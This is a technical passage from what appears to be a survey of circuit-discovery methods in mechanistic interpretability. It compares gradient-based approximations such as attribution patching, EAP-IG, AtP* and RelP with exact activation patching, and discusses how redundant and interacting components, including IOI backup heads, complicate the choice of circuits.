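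Features in the same sublayer still move together, so if *x* and *y* share a sublayer, each gets an estimate of −3, as with EAP-IG. If they are in different sublayers, *y* keeps its clean value while *x* moves, and the estimate for *x* equals its exact effect of −6.

AutoCircuit, a circuit-finding library by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, is designed to avoid the extra computation of handling sublayers separately. In each run, it blends every component's current output with its corrupted output. But a later component's current output already reflects the changes made to earlier ones. Suppose a later component depends linearly on an earlier one, and the blend is half clean and half corrupted. The earlier component moves halfway to its corrupted output, which moves the later one halfway too. Blending the later component's output again takes it three quarters of the way. The method needs only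 *m* forward and backward passes, but later layers move further along the path than the formula specifies.

### An adaptive path

A straight path can spend much of its length where the metric is flat. On one IOI edge, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found gradients close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method, EAP with GradPath, chooses each point using the model's own gradients. It starts at the clean activation, measures the squared distance between the model's output there and its output at the corrupted activation, and takes a step that reduces this distance:

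*next point = current point − g / ‖g‖*

Here *g* is the gradient of the squared distance. Dividing *g* by its length makes every step one unit long. The edge score is still the change in *u*'s output multiplied by the average gradient of the metric at *v*'s input, but the average is over the *k* points on this path. Zhang and colleagues use *k* = 5.

Each step of EAP-GP needs one forward and one backward pass to place the point, and another of each to score the edges. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore say it takes about twice as much compute as EAP-IG. Zhang and colleagues measured a larger difference on IOI, where EAP took 12.6 seconds, EAP-IG 49.7 and EAP-GP 232.5. The formulas by Zhang and colleagues describe a path for each activation, which would require separate runs. The toolkit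 by Seth and colleagues instead builds one path that starts from the clean prompt's embeddings, so all the edges can share it.

In the sigmoid example, the unit steps land on *s* = 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the estimate is −2.38. The path ends at the corrupted value only because the two values are five units apart. If they were 20 units apart, five steps would cover a quarter of the distance.

EAP-GP's scoring formula multiplies the average gradient by the overall change, whereas a path integral multiplies each gradient by the step taken at that point. Adding steps therefore does not necessarily bring the EAP-GP score closer to the exact effect. Avoiding flat regions makes the effect look too large when the metric really is flat for part of a patch, because the near-zero slopes there belong in the average.

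### Recomputing the attention softmax

A query or key feeds directly into the attention softmax, which is cheap to recompute. AtP\*, the improved version of attribution patching by Kramár and colleagues, therefore calculates the patched attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. For a query, the estimate is

*estimate = (patched attention weights − clean attention weights) · gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights*

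The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the keys and attention weights.
3. Combine the corrupted queries with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the patched weights.
4. Multiply each change in weight by its gradient from the clean run and add up the results.

In the sigmoid example, the attention weight changes by −0.713 and the gradient with respect to that weight is 3. The estimate is −2.14, which is exact because the metric is linear after the softmax. In a real model, the later layers are also nonlinear, and AtP\* does not correct the error this causes.

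Keys take more work because the token at a key's own position and every later token can attend to it. Recomputing the softmax separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this time by using the fact that changing one attention score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other. Suppose a query gives three positions weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and patching the first key lowers its weight to 0.2. The other two keep their ratio of 3 to 1, so they split the remaining 0.8 into 0.6 and 0.2. One new weight is therefore enough to calculate the rest, and the time grows with the square of the prompt length instead. The corrections for queries and keys together take less compute than two forward passes.

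MLP neurons also have a non-linearity close by, their activation function. When Kramár and colleagues patch single neurons, they patch the value after this function, so the change does not pass through it. For an edge that ends at a neuron, they suggest estimating the change in the neuron's input linearly, applying the activation function exactly, and using gradients from there on, as with attention. For the earlier ReLU neuron, whose input goes from −1 to 3, this gives the correct rise in output from 0 to 3.

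### Dropping one layer at a time

Recomputing the softmax does not help much when two large effects nearly cancel and a small error in one hides the total. AtP\* handles this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's *L* layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value. If one of the cancelling effects passes through the dropped layer, the other is no longer cancelled.

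GradDrop then combines the estimates:

*score = (1 / (L − 1)) Σ |estimate with layer ℓ dropped|*

The sum runs over all *L* layers, but dropping the component's own layer always gives zero, so the formula divides by *L* − 1. For a dataset, Kramár and colleagues average this score over the prompt pairs.

In the earlier cancellation example, the estimates were +1.0 for the direct effect and −0.99 for the indirect effect, for a total of 0.01 instead of 0.10. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.0, dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (1.0 + 0 + 10 × 0.01)/11, or 0.10.

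The match with the true effect is a coincidence, since the same calculation would give 0.05 in a 24-layer model. GradDrop is meant to keep such a component from falling to the bottom of the ranking. Its score has no sign and does not reliably measure the size of the effect.

Kramár and colleagues argue that GradDrop rarely inflates other scores much. Most components depend on only a few later layers, so dropping any other layer leaves their estimates unchanged. But the method can't separate cancelling effects that pass through the same layer, for example through two heads in layer 8, because each backward pass either keeps both effects or drops both.

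The procedure adds *L* backward passes to attribution patching. Reusing intermediate results reduces the added computation to the equivalent of (*L* + 1)/2 backward passes, because two passes that drop different layers are identical until they reach the higher of the two layers. All the backward passes use the same clean forward pass.

### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. With *δ* for the change in activation and *H* for the Hessian at the clean activation, the corrected estimate is

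*corrected estimate = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ*

The formula needs only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) *Hδ*, not the full Hessian, which can be very large. An MLP layer's output in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers at each token position, so its Hessian for a single position has almost 590,000 entries. Computing *Hδ* takes two backward passes. The first gives the gradient, and the software records the steps of the calculation. The dot product of the gradient and *δ* is a single number, and the second pass differentiates that number with respect to the activation to give *Hδ*. The correction is half the dot product of *Hδ* and *δ*. In Zhang and Wang's measurements, the whole procedure took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

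In the sigmoid example, the correction is −0.64, which changes the estimate from −0.26 to −0.90. This is closer to the exact effect of −2.14 but still less than half its size, because the slope and the curvature are both measured at the clean end of the patch, where the curve is nearly flat.

A multi-step version divides the patch into *K* equal parts and calculates a new slope and curvature at the start of each:

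*estimate = Σ [ (δ/K) · ∇M(aₖ) + ½ (δ/K)ᵀ H(aₖ) (δ/K) ]*

where *aₖ = a + kδ/K* and *k* runs from 0 to *K* − 1. The error left after one full-length correction is at most *L₃‖δ‖³/6*, where *L₃* limits how fast the Hessian changes. Each shorter step has a bound *K*³ times smaller, and there are *K* steps, so the total is at most

*L₃‖δ‖³ / (6K²)*

Doubling the number of steps divides this bound by four. In the sigmoid example, five steps give −2.19 and ten give −2.15, so the error falls from 0.047 to 0.013, which is close to the predicted factor of four.

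The simpler midpoint average reached the same −2.15 here with five backward passes, while ten steps of the multi-step correction use 20. For a smooth metric, the midpoint error also falls as the inverse square of the number of steps. EAP-IG's sampling includes only one end of the path, so its integration error generally falls only as the inverse of the number of steps.

The computation needed for the correction also depends on whether components can share the second backward pass. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head per prompt in their experimental comparisons, but elsewhere they describe a batched version that corrects all components with two backward passes per prompt. The batched version is a different calculation because it also includes how each component's slope changes when the others move.

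In the product example, the metric is linear in *x* when *y* is fixed, so *x* has no curvature of its own and its estimate correctly stays at −6. In the batched version, the Hessian also contains a cross-term of 1 between *x* and *y*. This adds ½ × (−2) × 1 × (−3) = 3, which changes the score for *x* to −3, the share EAP-IG assigns it with many steps. This is a worse estimate of the exact effect than the uncorrected −6.

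The batched form of the second-order correction is accurate for single components only when the interactions between them are small. Correcting each component separately avoids this problem but needs an additional backward pass for each, which takes more compute than the one forward pass needed for an exact patch. The correction therefore saves compute over exact testing only in its batched form.

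### Different rules for the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RelP*, needs no additional passes. It keeps the form of attribution patching but replaces the gradient:

*score = (a′ − a) · modified gradient*

RelP's modified gradient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass a network's output backwards and divide it among the inputs of each operation. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP to trace circuits and describes its main rules, which change only the backward pass. They treat nonlinear functions such as SiLU and softmax as constant multipliers, halve the gradient when it passes through an elementwise product, and stop it from flowing through queries and keys.

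Treating a function as a constant multiplier means replacing its slope with the ratio of its output to its input. At an input of −2, SiLU outputs −0.238, so the multiplier is 0.119, while the true slope is −0.091. If a patch changes the input from −2 to 2, the output rises by 2.0. The ordinary gradient gives an estimated fall of 0.36. The multiplier gives an estimated rise of 0.48, which has the right sign but is less than a quarter of the true change. The multiplier would be exact if the patched input were zero, because SiLU outputs zero there. Nanda's suggestion to treat the length in LayerNorm as a constant applies the same idea to a single operation.

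The halving rule prevents double counting. In the product example, it reduces the slope with respect to *x* from 3 to 1.5 and the slope with respect to *y* from 2 to 1. Each activation then scores −3, and the scores add up to the joint effect. The rule matters in models such as Llama, whose MLPs multiply two sets of activations together. However, as with EAP-IG, the score no longer matches the effect of patching one activation alone.

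Blocking the gradient through queries and keys matters more, because it gives a score of zero to any head whose only effect is to change where a later head attends. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit contains such heads, which make the Name Movers attend less to the repeated name by changing their queries. The patched query in the sigmoid example also scores zero, although its exact effect is −2.14. AtP\* uses additional compute to estimate these effects accurately, whereas this version of RelP leaves them out.

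GIM, by Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2026), also changes the backward pass through the softmax, but does so to account for self-repair, in which the model compensates for a patch. For example, if two positions carry the same useful information and a patch lowers the attention score of one, the softmax gives more weight to the other, and the output barely changes.

The ordinary softmax gradient includes the compensation. With *pᵢ* for the attention weight on position *i* and *gᵢ* for the slope of the metric with respect to that weight,

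*slope with respect to score j = pⱼ (gⱼ − Σ pᵢgᵢ)*

If each of the two positions has a weight of 0.5 and a slope of 3, the resulting slope is 0.5 × (3 − 3), or zero. Without the sum, it would be 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. The sum represents the weight that moves between positions. According to Zhang and Wang, GIM removes the self-repair term from the gradient because that term makes contributing components look less important than they are.

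But zero is the correct estimate for the effect of changing one score, because the other position takes over. GIM therefore gives credit to redundant components that activation patching would miss. Zhang and Wang note that GIM is meant to find faithful edge-level circuits, not to estimate the effects of single components accurately.

### Attribution graphs

Another approach is to remove the nonlinear operations from the model under study. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces the MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input while using only a few active features at a time. It then holds the attention weights and the LayerNorm scaling factors at their values on the prompt. Between one feature and the next, the model now only adds vectors and multiplies them by fixed matrices, so the effect of one feature on another's input is linear.

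An attribution graph has these features as nodes, along with the input tokens and the output logits. For a source feature *s* and a later feature *t*, the score of the edge is

*score(s → t) = activation of s × total weight of the linear routes from s to t*

The routes include the residual stream and any attention heads that carry information between token positions. They do not pass through other features, which have their own nodes and edges. The scores do not depend on a corrupted prompt.

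In this frozen model, each feature's input is exactly the sum of its sources' scores. Suppose one source has an activation of 2 and a route weight of 0.4, while another has an activation of 1 and a route weight of −0.3. Their scores are 0.8 and −0.3, so the target's input is 0.5 if nothing else feeds it. Removing the first source lowers that input by 0.8, to −0.3.

The target feature's output can change by a different amount than its input. If the feature outputs zero for negative inputs, and its input falls by 0.8, from 0.5 to −0.3, its output falls by only 0.5, from 0.5 to 0. Multiplying edge scores along a chain of features therefore does not give the exact effect of removing the first feature.

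The graph also leaves out how the attention patterns arise. It can show that a head copied information from Mary's name to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to that name. In the sigmoid example, the graph would have no edge for the query's effect on attention. Removing a feature from the real model may change later attention patterns, but the frozen model holds those patterns fixed.

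Transcoders also reproduce the MLPs imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes for the difference between the real and reconstructed outputs. These nodes make the totals correct on the prompt being studied, but they have no incoming edges, so the graph does not show what produces the errors.

Calculating the edges takes one backward pass per target, starting from that target's input. A graph with 1,000 features therefore takes about 1,000 backward passes. This is far more than attribution patching needs, but it gives the connections between all those features, not only their effects on one metric.

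Arora and colleagues build attribution graphs from ordinary MLP neurons. They leave the forward pass unchanged and use RelP's rules to make the backward pass linear, so they need neither transcoders nor error nodes. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the modified gradient of the sum of the five largest logits. By default, they keep the neurons that score above 0.5 percent of that sum. The graph doesn't show how attention patterns form, because RelP's rules block the gradient through queries and keys.

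### Passes and targets

The compute requirements below are for one prompt pair, or for one prompt with attribution graphs. *L* is the number of layers, and *m*, *k* and *K* are numbers of steps.

| Method | Passes | Error targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | None |
| EAP-IG | *m* + 1 forward, *m* backward | Slopes near zero on the clean prompt |
| Sparse feature circuits | About *m* forward and *m* backward per sublayer | Slopes near zero at the clean activation |
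| EAP-GP | About 2*k* forward, 2*k* backward | Flat regions on the straight path |
| AtP\*, softmax correction | Attribution patching plus the compute of less than 2 forward | Saturated attention, for queries and keys |
| AtP\*, GradDrop | Attribution patching plus *L* backward | Cancellation between routes through different layers |
| HVP correction, batched | 2 forward, 2 backward | Curvature at the clean activation |
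| Multi-step HVP, batched | *K* + 1 forward, 2*K* backward | Curvature that changes along the patch |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | Misleading local slopes, double counting in products |
| GIM | 2 forward, 1 backward | Low scores caused by self-repair in attention |
| Attribution graphs | 1 forward, 1 backward per target | Nonlinearity between features, removed by freezing |

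## Why scores for single components can miss the best set

Even perfect estimates of component effects might not produce the best circuit. Exact effects come from patching components one at a time, whereas a faithfulness test corrupts many at once. If components interact, a component that scores zero may still be essential. Hanna and colleagues warn that scoring each edge independently may give a worse circuit than a search, even when the scores are exact.

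### Components that can replace each other

Suppose two components have activations *a* and *b*, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is

*M = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)*

The metric is 1 if either activation is 1, like a logical OR. Corrupting *a* alone leaves it at 1 − (1 × 0) = 1, so the exact effect of *a* is zero, as is that of *b*. The slope with respect to *a* at the clean activations is 1 − *b*, which is also zero. Activation patching and attribution patching therefore both give these components a score of zero and rank them below any other component with a measurable effect. But corrupting both takes the metric from 1 to 0, so a circuit that leaves both out loses the whole behaviour.

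Averaging gradients along the joint path, as EAP-IG does, gives both components nonzero scores. When *a* and *b* both equal *t*, the slope with respect to each is 1 − *t*, which averages ½ as *t* goes from 0 to 1. Each component changes by −1, so each scores −½, and the scores add up to the joint effect. EAP-IG's usual five blends give slopes of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, for a score of −0.4. The exact effect of changing either component alone is zero, so this estimate is wrong, but it is more useful than the exact value for building a circuit.

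### Components that need each other

Now suppose the metric is *M = ab*, with the same clean and corrupted values. Noising finds both components and denoising finds neither, as with the neuron that needed signals from two heads. This is the reverse of the redundant case. The slopes of *ab* at the corrupted activations are also zero, so a gradient taken there misses both components.

| Change in the metric | *M* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *M* = *ab* |
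|---|---|---|
| Noising one component | 0 | −1 |
| Noising both | −1 | −1 |
| Denoising one component | +1 | 0 |
| Denoising both | +1 | +1 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extend this to circuits built from AND, OR and ADDER gates, where the inputs to an ADDER gate contribute separately. They show that noising recovers every input to AND and ADDER gates, while denoising recovers every input to OR and ADDER gates. Running both therefore helps to sort the edges, because an edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. The two circuits must use comparable thresholds, or some ADDER inputs end up in the wrong group.

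Chen and colleagues also conclude that gradient methods based on noising find no OR inputs. That holds for a gradient taken at the clean activations, but the joint-path score of −½ is an exception.

### Deleting components one at a time

A greedy deletion search starts with the whole model and removes a component whenever the metric survives its removal. In the redundant case, it proceeds as follows:

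1. Corrupt *a*. The metric stays at 1, so the search deletes *a*.
2. With *a* held at 0, the metric is now equal to *b*.
3. Corrupt *b*. The metric falls to 0, so the search keeps *b*.

The result is a faithful circuit containing only *b*. A fixed ranking misses this circuit, but the search finds it because the search measures *b* after removing *a*. If the search tests *b* first, it keeps *a* instead.

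Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with a gradient-based pruning score on a one-layer toy transformer whose two attention heads feed an OR gate. ACDC deleted the first head it tested and kept the other, while pruning by the gradient-based score removed both.

Greedy deletion does not always find the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a version that goes through the components repeatedly until deleting any remaining one would make the circuit unfaithful. Suppose the metric is 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *ab*), so that a circuit is faithful if it keeps either *c* or both *a* and *b*. If the search deletes *c* first, it must keep both *a* and *b*. If it deletes *a* first, it can also delete *b* and finish with only *c*.

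All three noising effects are zero here, so we can't use them to choose the order of deletion. Denoising gives *c* a score of 1 and the others 0, and deleting the lowest-scoring components first leads to the smaller circuit.

### The smallest circuit and the complete one

A circuit containing only *b* is faithful in the redundant case, but it does not include everything the model can use. Wang and colleagues introduced a completeness test to detect such omissions. For any set *K* of components in the circuit, it removes *K* from both the circuit and the full model and compares their performance:

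*incompleteness = |performance of the circuit without K − performance of the model without K|*

With *K* = {*b*}, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has *a* and scores 1. The circuit containing both components matches the model for every choice of *K*.

Testing every *K* is impractical for the 26-head IOI circuit, which has about 67 million subsets of heads. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads as *K*, and the circuit looked complete. They then built *K* greedily, adding one head at a time to make the incompleteness as large as possible, and found sets where it reached up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference.

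"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it was more faithful by this measure. But knocking out classes of heads or random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

Chen and colleagues define completeness differently, requiring that removing the circuit from the model destroy the behaviour. The smallest set that meets this requirement contains every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate. The smallest faithful set contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest faithful set can serve as a compact account of normal behaviour, but predicting what happens after someone disables part of the model requires the redundant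 components too.

### Interactions between pairs and larger groups

The gates are examples of a general second-order effect. If several activations change together, by *δ₁*, *δ₂* and so on, the change in the metric is approximately

*Σ gᵢ · δᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ over pairs δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ*

Here *gᵢ* is the gradient for component *i*, and the Hessian block *Hᵢⱼ* measures how *gᵢ* changes as component *j* changes. Patching components separately captures the first two sums but misses the third. In the redundant case, the first two sums are zero and the pair term is −1, which is the entire joint effect. In the joint-requirement case, the individual effects add up to −2 and the pair term is +1, so the joint effect is −1.

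Zhang and Wang note that these pair terms affect the result of patching several components together but not the ranking of single components. Correcting for each component's own curvature therefore cannot account for them.

A set of *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of runs needed to test every pair grows with *n*². GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but its 32,491 edges form about 528 million. Testing every pair of edges at a thousand runs a second would take about six days for a single prompt pair.

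Testing every pair of components can still miss an interaction among three. If any one of three components is enough to preserve the behaviour, only corrupting all three changes it. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for the parity of three binary inputs. Some standard pair scores are zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and make it look like pairwise interaction. The researchers could test all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads, but each additional head doubles that number.

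*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) shows that the effect of corrupting a set of components equals the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. The IOI circuit has a large interaction with the rest of GPT-2 small. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit added 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit was intact, but reduced it once the circuit was corrupted.

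### Backup heads in IOI

Wang and colleagues found a real case of redundancy. When they knocked out all three Name Mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. They labelled the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the knockout "Backup Name Movers", although only four closely resembled the originals. They suggested that training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing heads.

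Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same compensation. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant head, in which case any score based only on those quantities is the same for both. Their method ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the Name Movers removed, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. The method needs only two runs per candidate head, plus two shared runs, but the researcher must already know which heads to remove first.

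They tested whether each method ranked the eight backups above the other 133 heads, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ablating single heads scored 0.603, attribution patching 0.650, EAP-IG 0.581 and AtP\* with GradDrop 0.665. Their method scored 0.941. It averaged 0.40 when, instead of the Name Movers, they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

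Gradients did nearly as well when Gong and colleagues used them in the same way. Comparing AtP\* scores before and after removing the Name Movers gave 0.938. The earlier gradient scores were poor mainly because they came from the intact model, where the backups contributed little.

EAP-IG gives a head that is silent on both prompts a score of zero on any path, because there is no change in activation to multiply by a gradient. Path averaging could find both redundant components in the OR example because both are active on the clean prompt.

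Redundancy also hides heads that are active in the intact model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that denoising head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head, while noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Denoising ranked the heads that detect the repeated name too low, because they help only when later heads are also working.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results also suggest that the "backup" label covers heads with different roles. Head 10.2's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when they corrupted the Name Movers, as expected of a backup. But three of the four heads that most resemble Name Movers had about the same effect either way.

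### What single patches leave undetermined

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask which mechanisms single patches can distinguish, whatever results they give. Suppose component A feeds component B, and one number describes each output, with clean values *a₀* and *b₀*. When A changes, B recomputes its output as *b = ma + c*. Patching A therefore reaches only points on that line, and patching B reaches only points where *a = a₀*. The expression

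*(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)*

is zero at all of these points. Adding any multiple of it to a proposed mechanism leaves every prediction about single patches unchanged.

If A does not affect B and both clean values are 1, the expression becomes (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1). Subtracting it from a constant metric of 1 gives the redundant case, *M* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Single patches therefore cannot distinguish two redundant components from two irrelevant ones, even if the researcher tries every replacement value.

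The number of interactions that single patches cannot detect grows quickly with the number of components. With two components, a cubic polynomial has 10 coefficients, and single patches determine 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30 percent undetermined. With five components, it has 56 coefficients and single patches determine only 16 combinations, leaving 71.4 percent undetermined. These figures assume linear connections. If the connection is a normalisation, single patches miss only interactions of degree five or higher, and if it is a softmax or a gate, they miss no polynomial interactions.

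In real models, B's recomputed values scatter around the line, so the interaction is not completely invisible. Kadu and colleagues measured how detectable such an interaction would be in 185 runs, each on a pair of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 runs, the mean square of the interaction expression was more than ten times larger when they patched both layers than when they patched one. In 180 runs, the increase from joint patching was larger than for 95 percent of randomly chosen expressions. The runs shared prompts and tasks, and Kadu and colleagues designed the analysis after inspecting the data. The comparison shows only how easily a researcher could detect such an interaction, not whether the models contain one.

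To test for an interaction directly, they propose a four-point contrast. With *Y* for the metric and primes for replaced outputs,

*T = Y(A′, B′) − Y(A′, B) − Y(A, B′) + Y(A, B)*

*T* is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. It is −1 in the redundant case and +1 in the joint-requirement case, matching the pair terms. Single patching gives only the last two values. Measuring the first two requires changing A while holding B's output fixed, once at its replacement value and once at its clean value.

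Kadu and colleagues applied the contrast to IOI. A was one of the S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, and B was a Name Mover. In the median run, the typical size of *T* was only 2.62 percent of the Name Mover's usual effect, although the largest value in a run was typically 17.4 percent. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction. A comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of the contrasts for those heads were too close to numerical noise.

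This result does not rule out strong interactions elsewhere in the circuit. The S-Inhibition head influences the Name Mover mainly through the Name Mover's attention, and the test excludes that influence by fixing the Name Mover's output. The backup heads can still respond, but the test does not measure their interaction with the Name Movers.

### When testing sets can help

If the effects of components add up, choosing the components with the highest exact effects gives the set of that size with the highest metric. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that a component does not interact with the rest of the model when the later layers are linear over the range of the patch, or when its effect is separable from that of everything else. They found no interactions in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs. In trained models, interactions were small when the clean and corrupted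 prompts were very similar. Noising and denoising rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task where the prompts differed by one word, but only 0.15 on IOI in GPT-2 medium with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt.

Testing components in sets can improve measured faithfulness even when the components don't interact, because the goal is to match the model's score rather than maximise it. Suppose four components have effects of 1.0, −0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 1.4. The two with the largest absolute effects give a circuit with a score of 0.4, while 1.0 and 0.5 give 1.5, which is much closer to the total. But the second circuit's score is close partly because the effects it leaves out, −0.6 and 0.5, nearly cancel, so the closer match does not make it a better account of the mechanism.

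When components interact, it matters whether a search removes or adds them. If a behaviour requires two components together, a search that removes one component at a time keeps both, since removing either breaks the behaviour. In a search that starts with an empty circuit and adds one component at a time, adding either of the two first gives no gain.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) shows that if adding a component never lowers the score, greedy addition finds a set that achieves at least 1 − *e*^(−γ) of the best possible score for its size. The number γ compares the gains from adding components separately with the gain from adding them together. When the gain from each component shrinks as the set grows, γ is 1 and the greedy set is guaranteed at least 63 percent of the best score. When components raise the score only together, their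 separate gains are zero, so γ is zero and there is no guarantee.

Li and colleagues also tested greedy addition on Pythia-410M, looking for heads that respond to the counts of two symbols in a prompt. They compared it with a ranking by exact single-head effects, using the same number of heads. On a scale with a maximum of 2, the sets found by greedy addition scored 0.13 to 0.17 higher when they contained between 3 and 12 heads, and only 0.015 higher when one head was enough. Some of this advantage may arise because the search optimised the score used in the comparison and the ranking did not. The guarantee does not cover this score either, since adding a head sometimes lowered it.

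Ablating components together can do much more damage than their individual effects suggest. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied small transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences and found early-layer components with high gradient scores but little individual effect. Ablating them together did 14 times as much damage as the individual results predicted. The gradient scores had therefore overestimated the components' individual effects, even though the components were important as a group.

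A search over sets also needs an ablation that removes the information carried by the ablated components. *FlyHack* (2026) tested a model of fly vision with 604 connections. With connections outside the set fixed at zero, sets built by ranking connections by their exact single effects needed a median of 320 connections to reproduce the behaviour, and greedy search found no adequate set of up to 60. With connections outside the set fixed at their average on the same stimulus, greedy search found an adequate set in 16 of 20 cases, using a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of those 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The others reproduced the behaviour because the replacement values still carried information about the stimulus.

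## Tests against exact activation patching

The most direct way to check a gradient estimate is to patch the same components exactly and compare the results. In these comparisons, attribution patching usually ranks most of the important components near the top. But its estimates of effect size can be far off, and in several experiments the errors are worst for the most important components.

### Edge scores on the docstring task

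Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact edge effects on the docstring task, whose four-layer attention-only model is small enough for exact tests. The agreement was weak, with an R² of 0.27 and a best-fit slope of 0.531. They took the slope to mean that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

The low slope of 0.531 comes from disagreement over individual edges, not from a general doubling. In a least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two variables' standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02. The estimates were therefore about as spread out as the exact effects.

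Some edges did have inflated scores. Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of one outlier from its clean value to its corrupted one. Surprisingly, the corruption slightly raised the logit difference. The curve was steepest at the clean end and then levelled off, so the gradient estimate, which extends the initial slope in a straight line, was too large. The curves for the other outliers they examined had the same shape. This is the opposite of the saturated attention weight, where the curve starts flat and the estimate is too small.

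### Finding the top nodes in Pythia

Overestimates matter less if a researcher verifies the top-ranked components, and Kramár and colleagues designed their experiments for this use. They used four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and counted each component at each token position as a separate node. Some experiments covered MLP neurons, and others covered the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads. The metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token.

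They used three single prompt pairs and two datasets:

- a factual pair, which asks for the country of Barcelona in the clean prompt and of Beijing in the corrupted one
- an IOI pair about Michael and Jessica in a bar, with a third name, Ashley, in the corrupted prompt
- two unrelated snippets of ordinary text, chosen at random
- 120 IOI pairs built from six names
- 100 pairs in which the model must choose between "a" and "an"

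For each method, Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then verify nodes in order until the *K* nodes with the largest exact effects had all been found. An ideal order would need exactly *K* passes. If the last of the top ten nodes is at position 400 in a ranking, finding all ten takes 400 passes plus the compute for the estimates, which is at least 40 times the ideal. To give each method a single score, they averaged the relative compute over all values of *K* on a logarithmic scale, with a weight of 1/*K*, so the top ten nodes count about as much as the next ninety. The ideal order scores 1.

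Attribution patching was compared with four methods that use only forward passes. The simplest one patches nodes one at a time in random order. On the Barcelona prompt, Pythia-12B has about five million neuron nodes, so this method needs about 2.6 million passes on average to reach the most important one. On datasets, a better version first patches each node on a few prompt pairs, then concentrates on the nodes with the largest effects so far.

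The other three patch many nodes at once and assume that their effects roughly add up. "Blocks" divides the nodes into fixed groups, patches each group, and then tests the members of the most influential groups first. "Hierarchical" does the same with groups inside larger groups. "Subsampling" patches random sets and scores a node by the difference between the average effect of the sets that contain it and of those that do not. If each node enters a set with probability *p* and nodes interact only in pairs, the expected score is

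*exact effect + p × (sum of the node's interactions with all other nodes)*

Kramár and colleagues used a *p* of 0.01 or 0.03, which keeps the bias small unless a node has many interactions or very strong ones.

Attribution patching found the top nodes with less compute than any of these methods, and AtP\* improved on it further. For attention nodes on the factual pair in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax, which moved many badly underrated queries and keys up the ranking. GradDrop, the other part of AtP\*, helped most with neurons, where it moved up the most important of those that attribution patching had ranked far too low.

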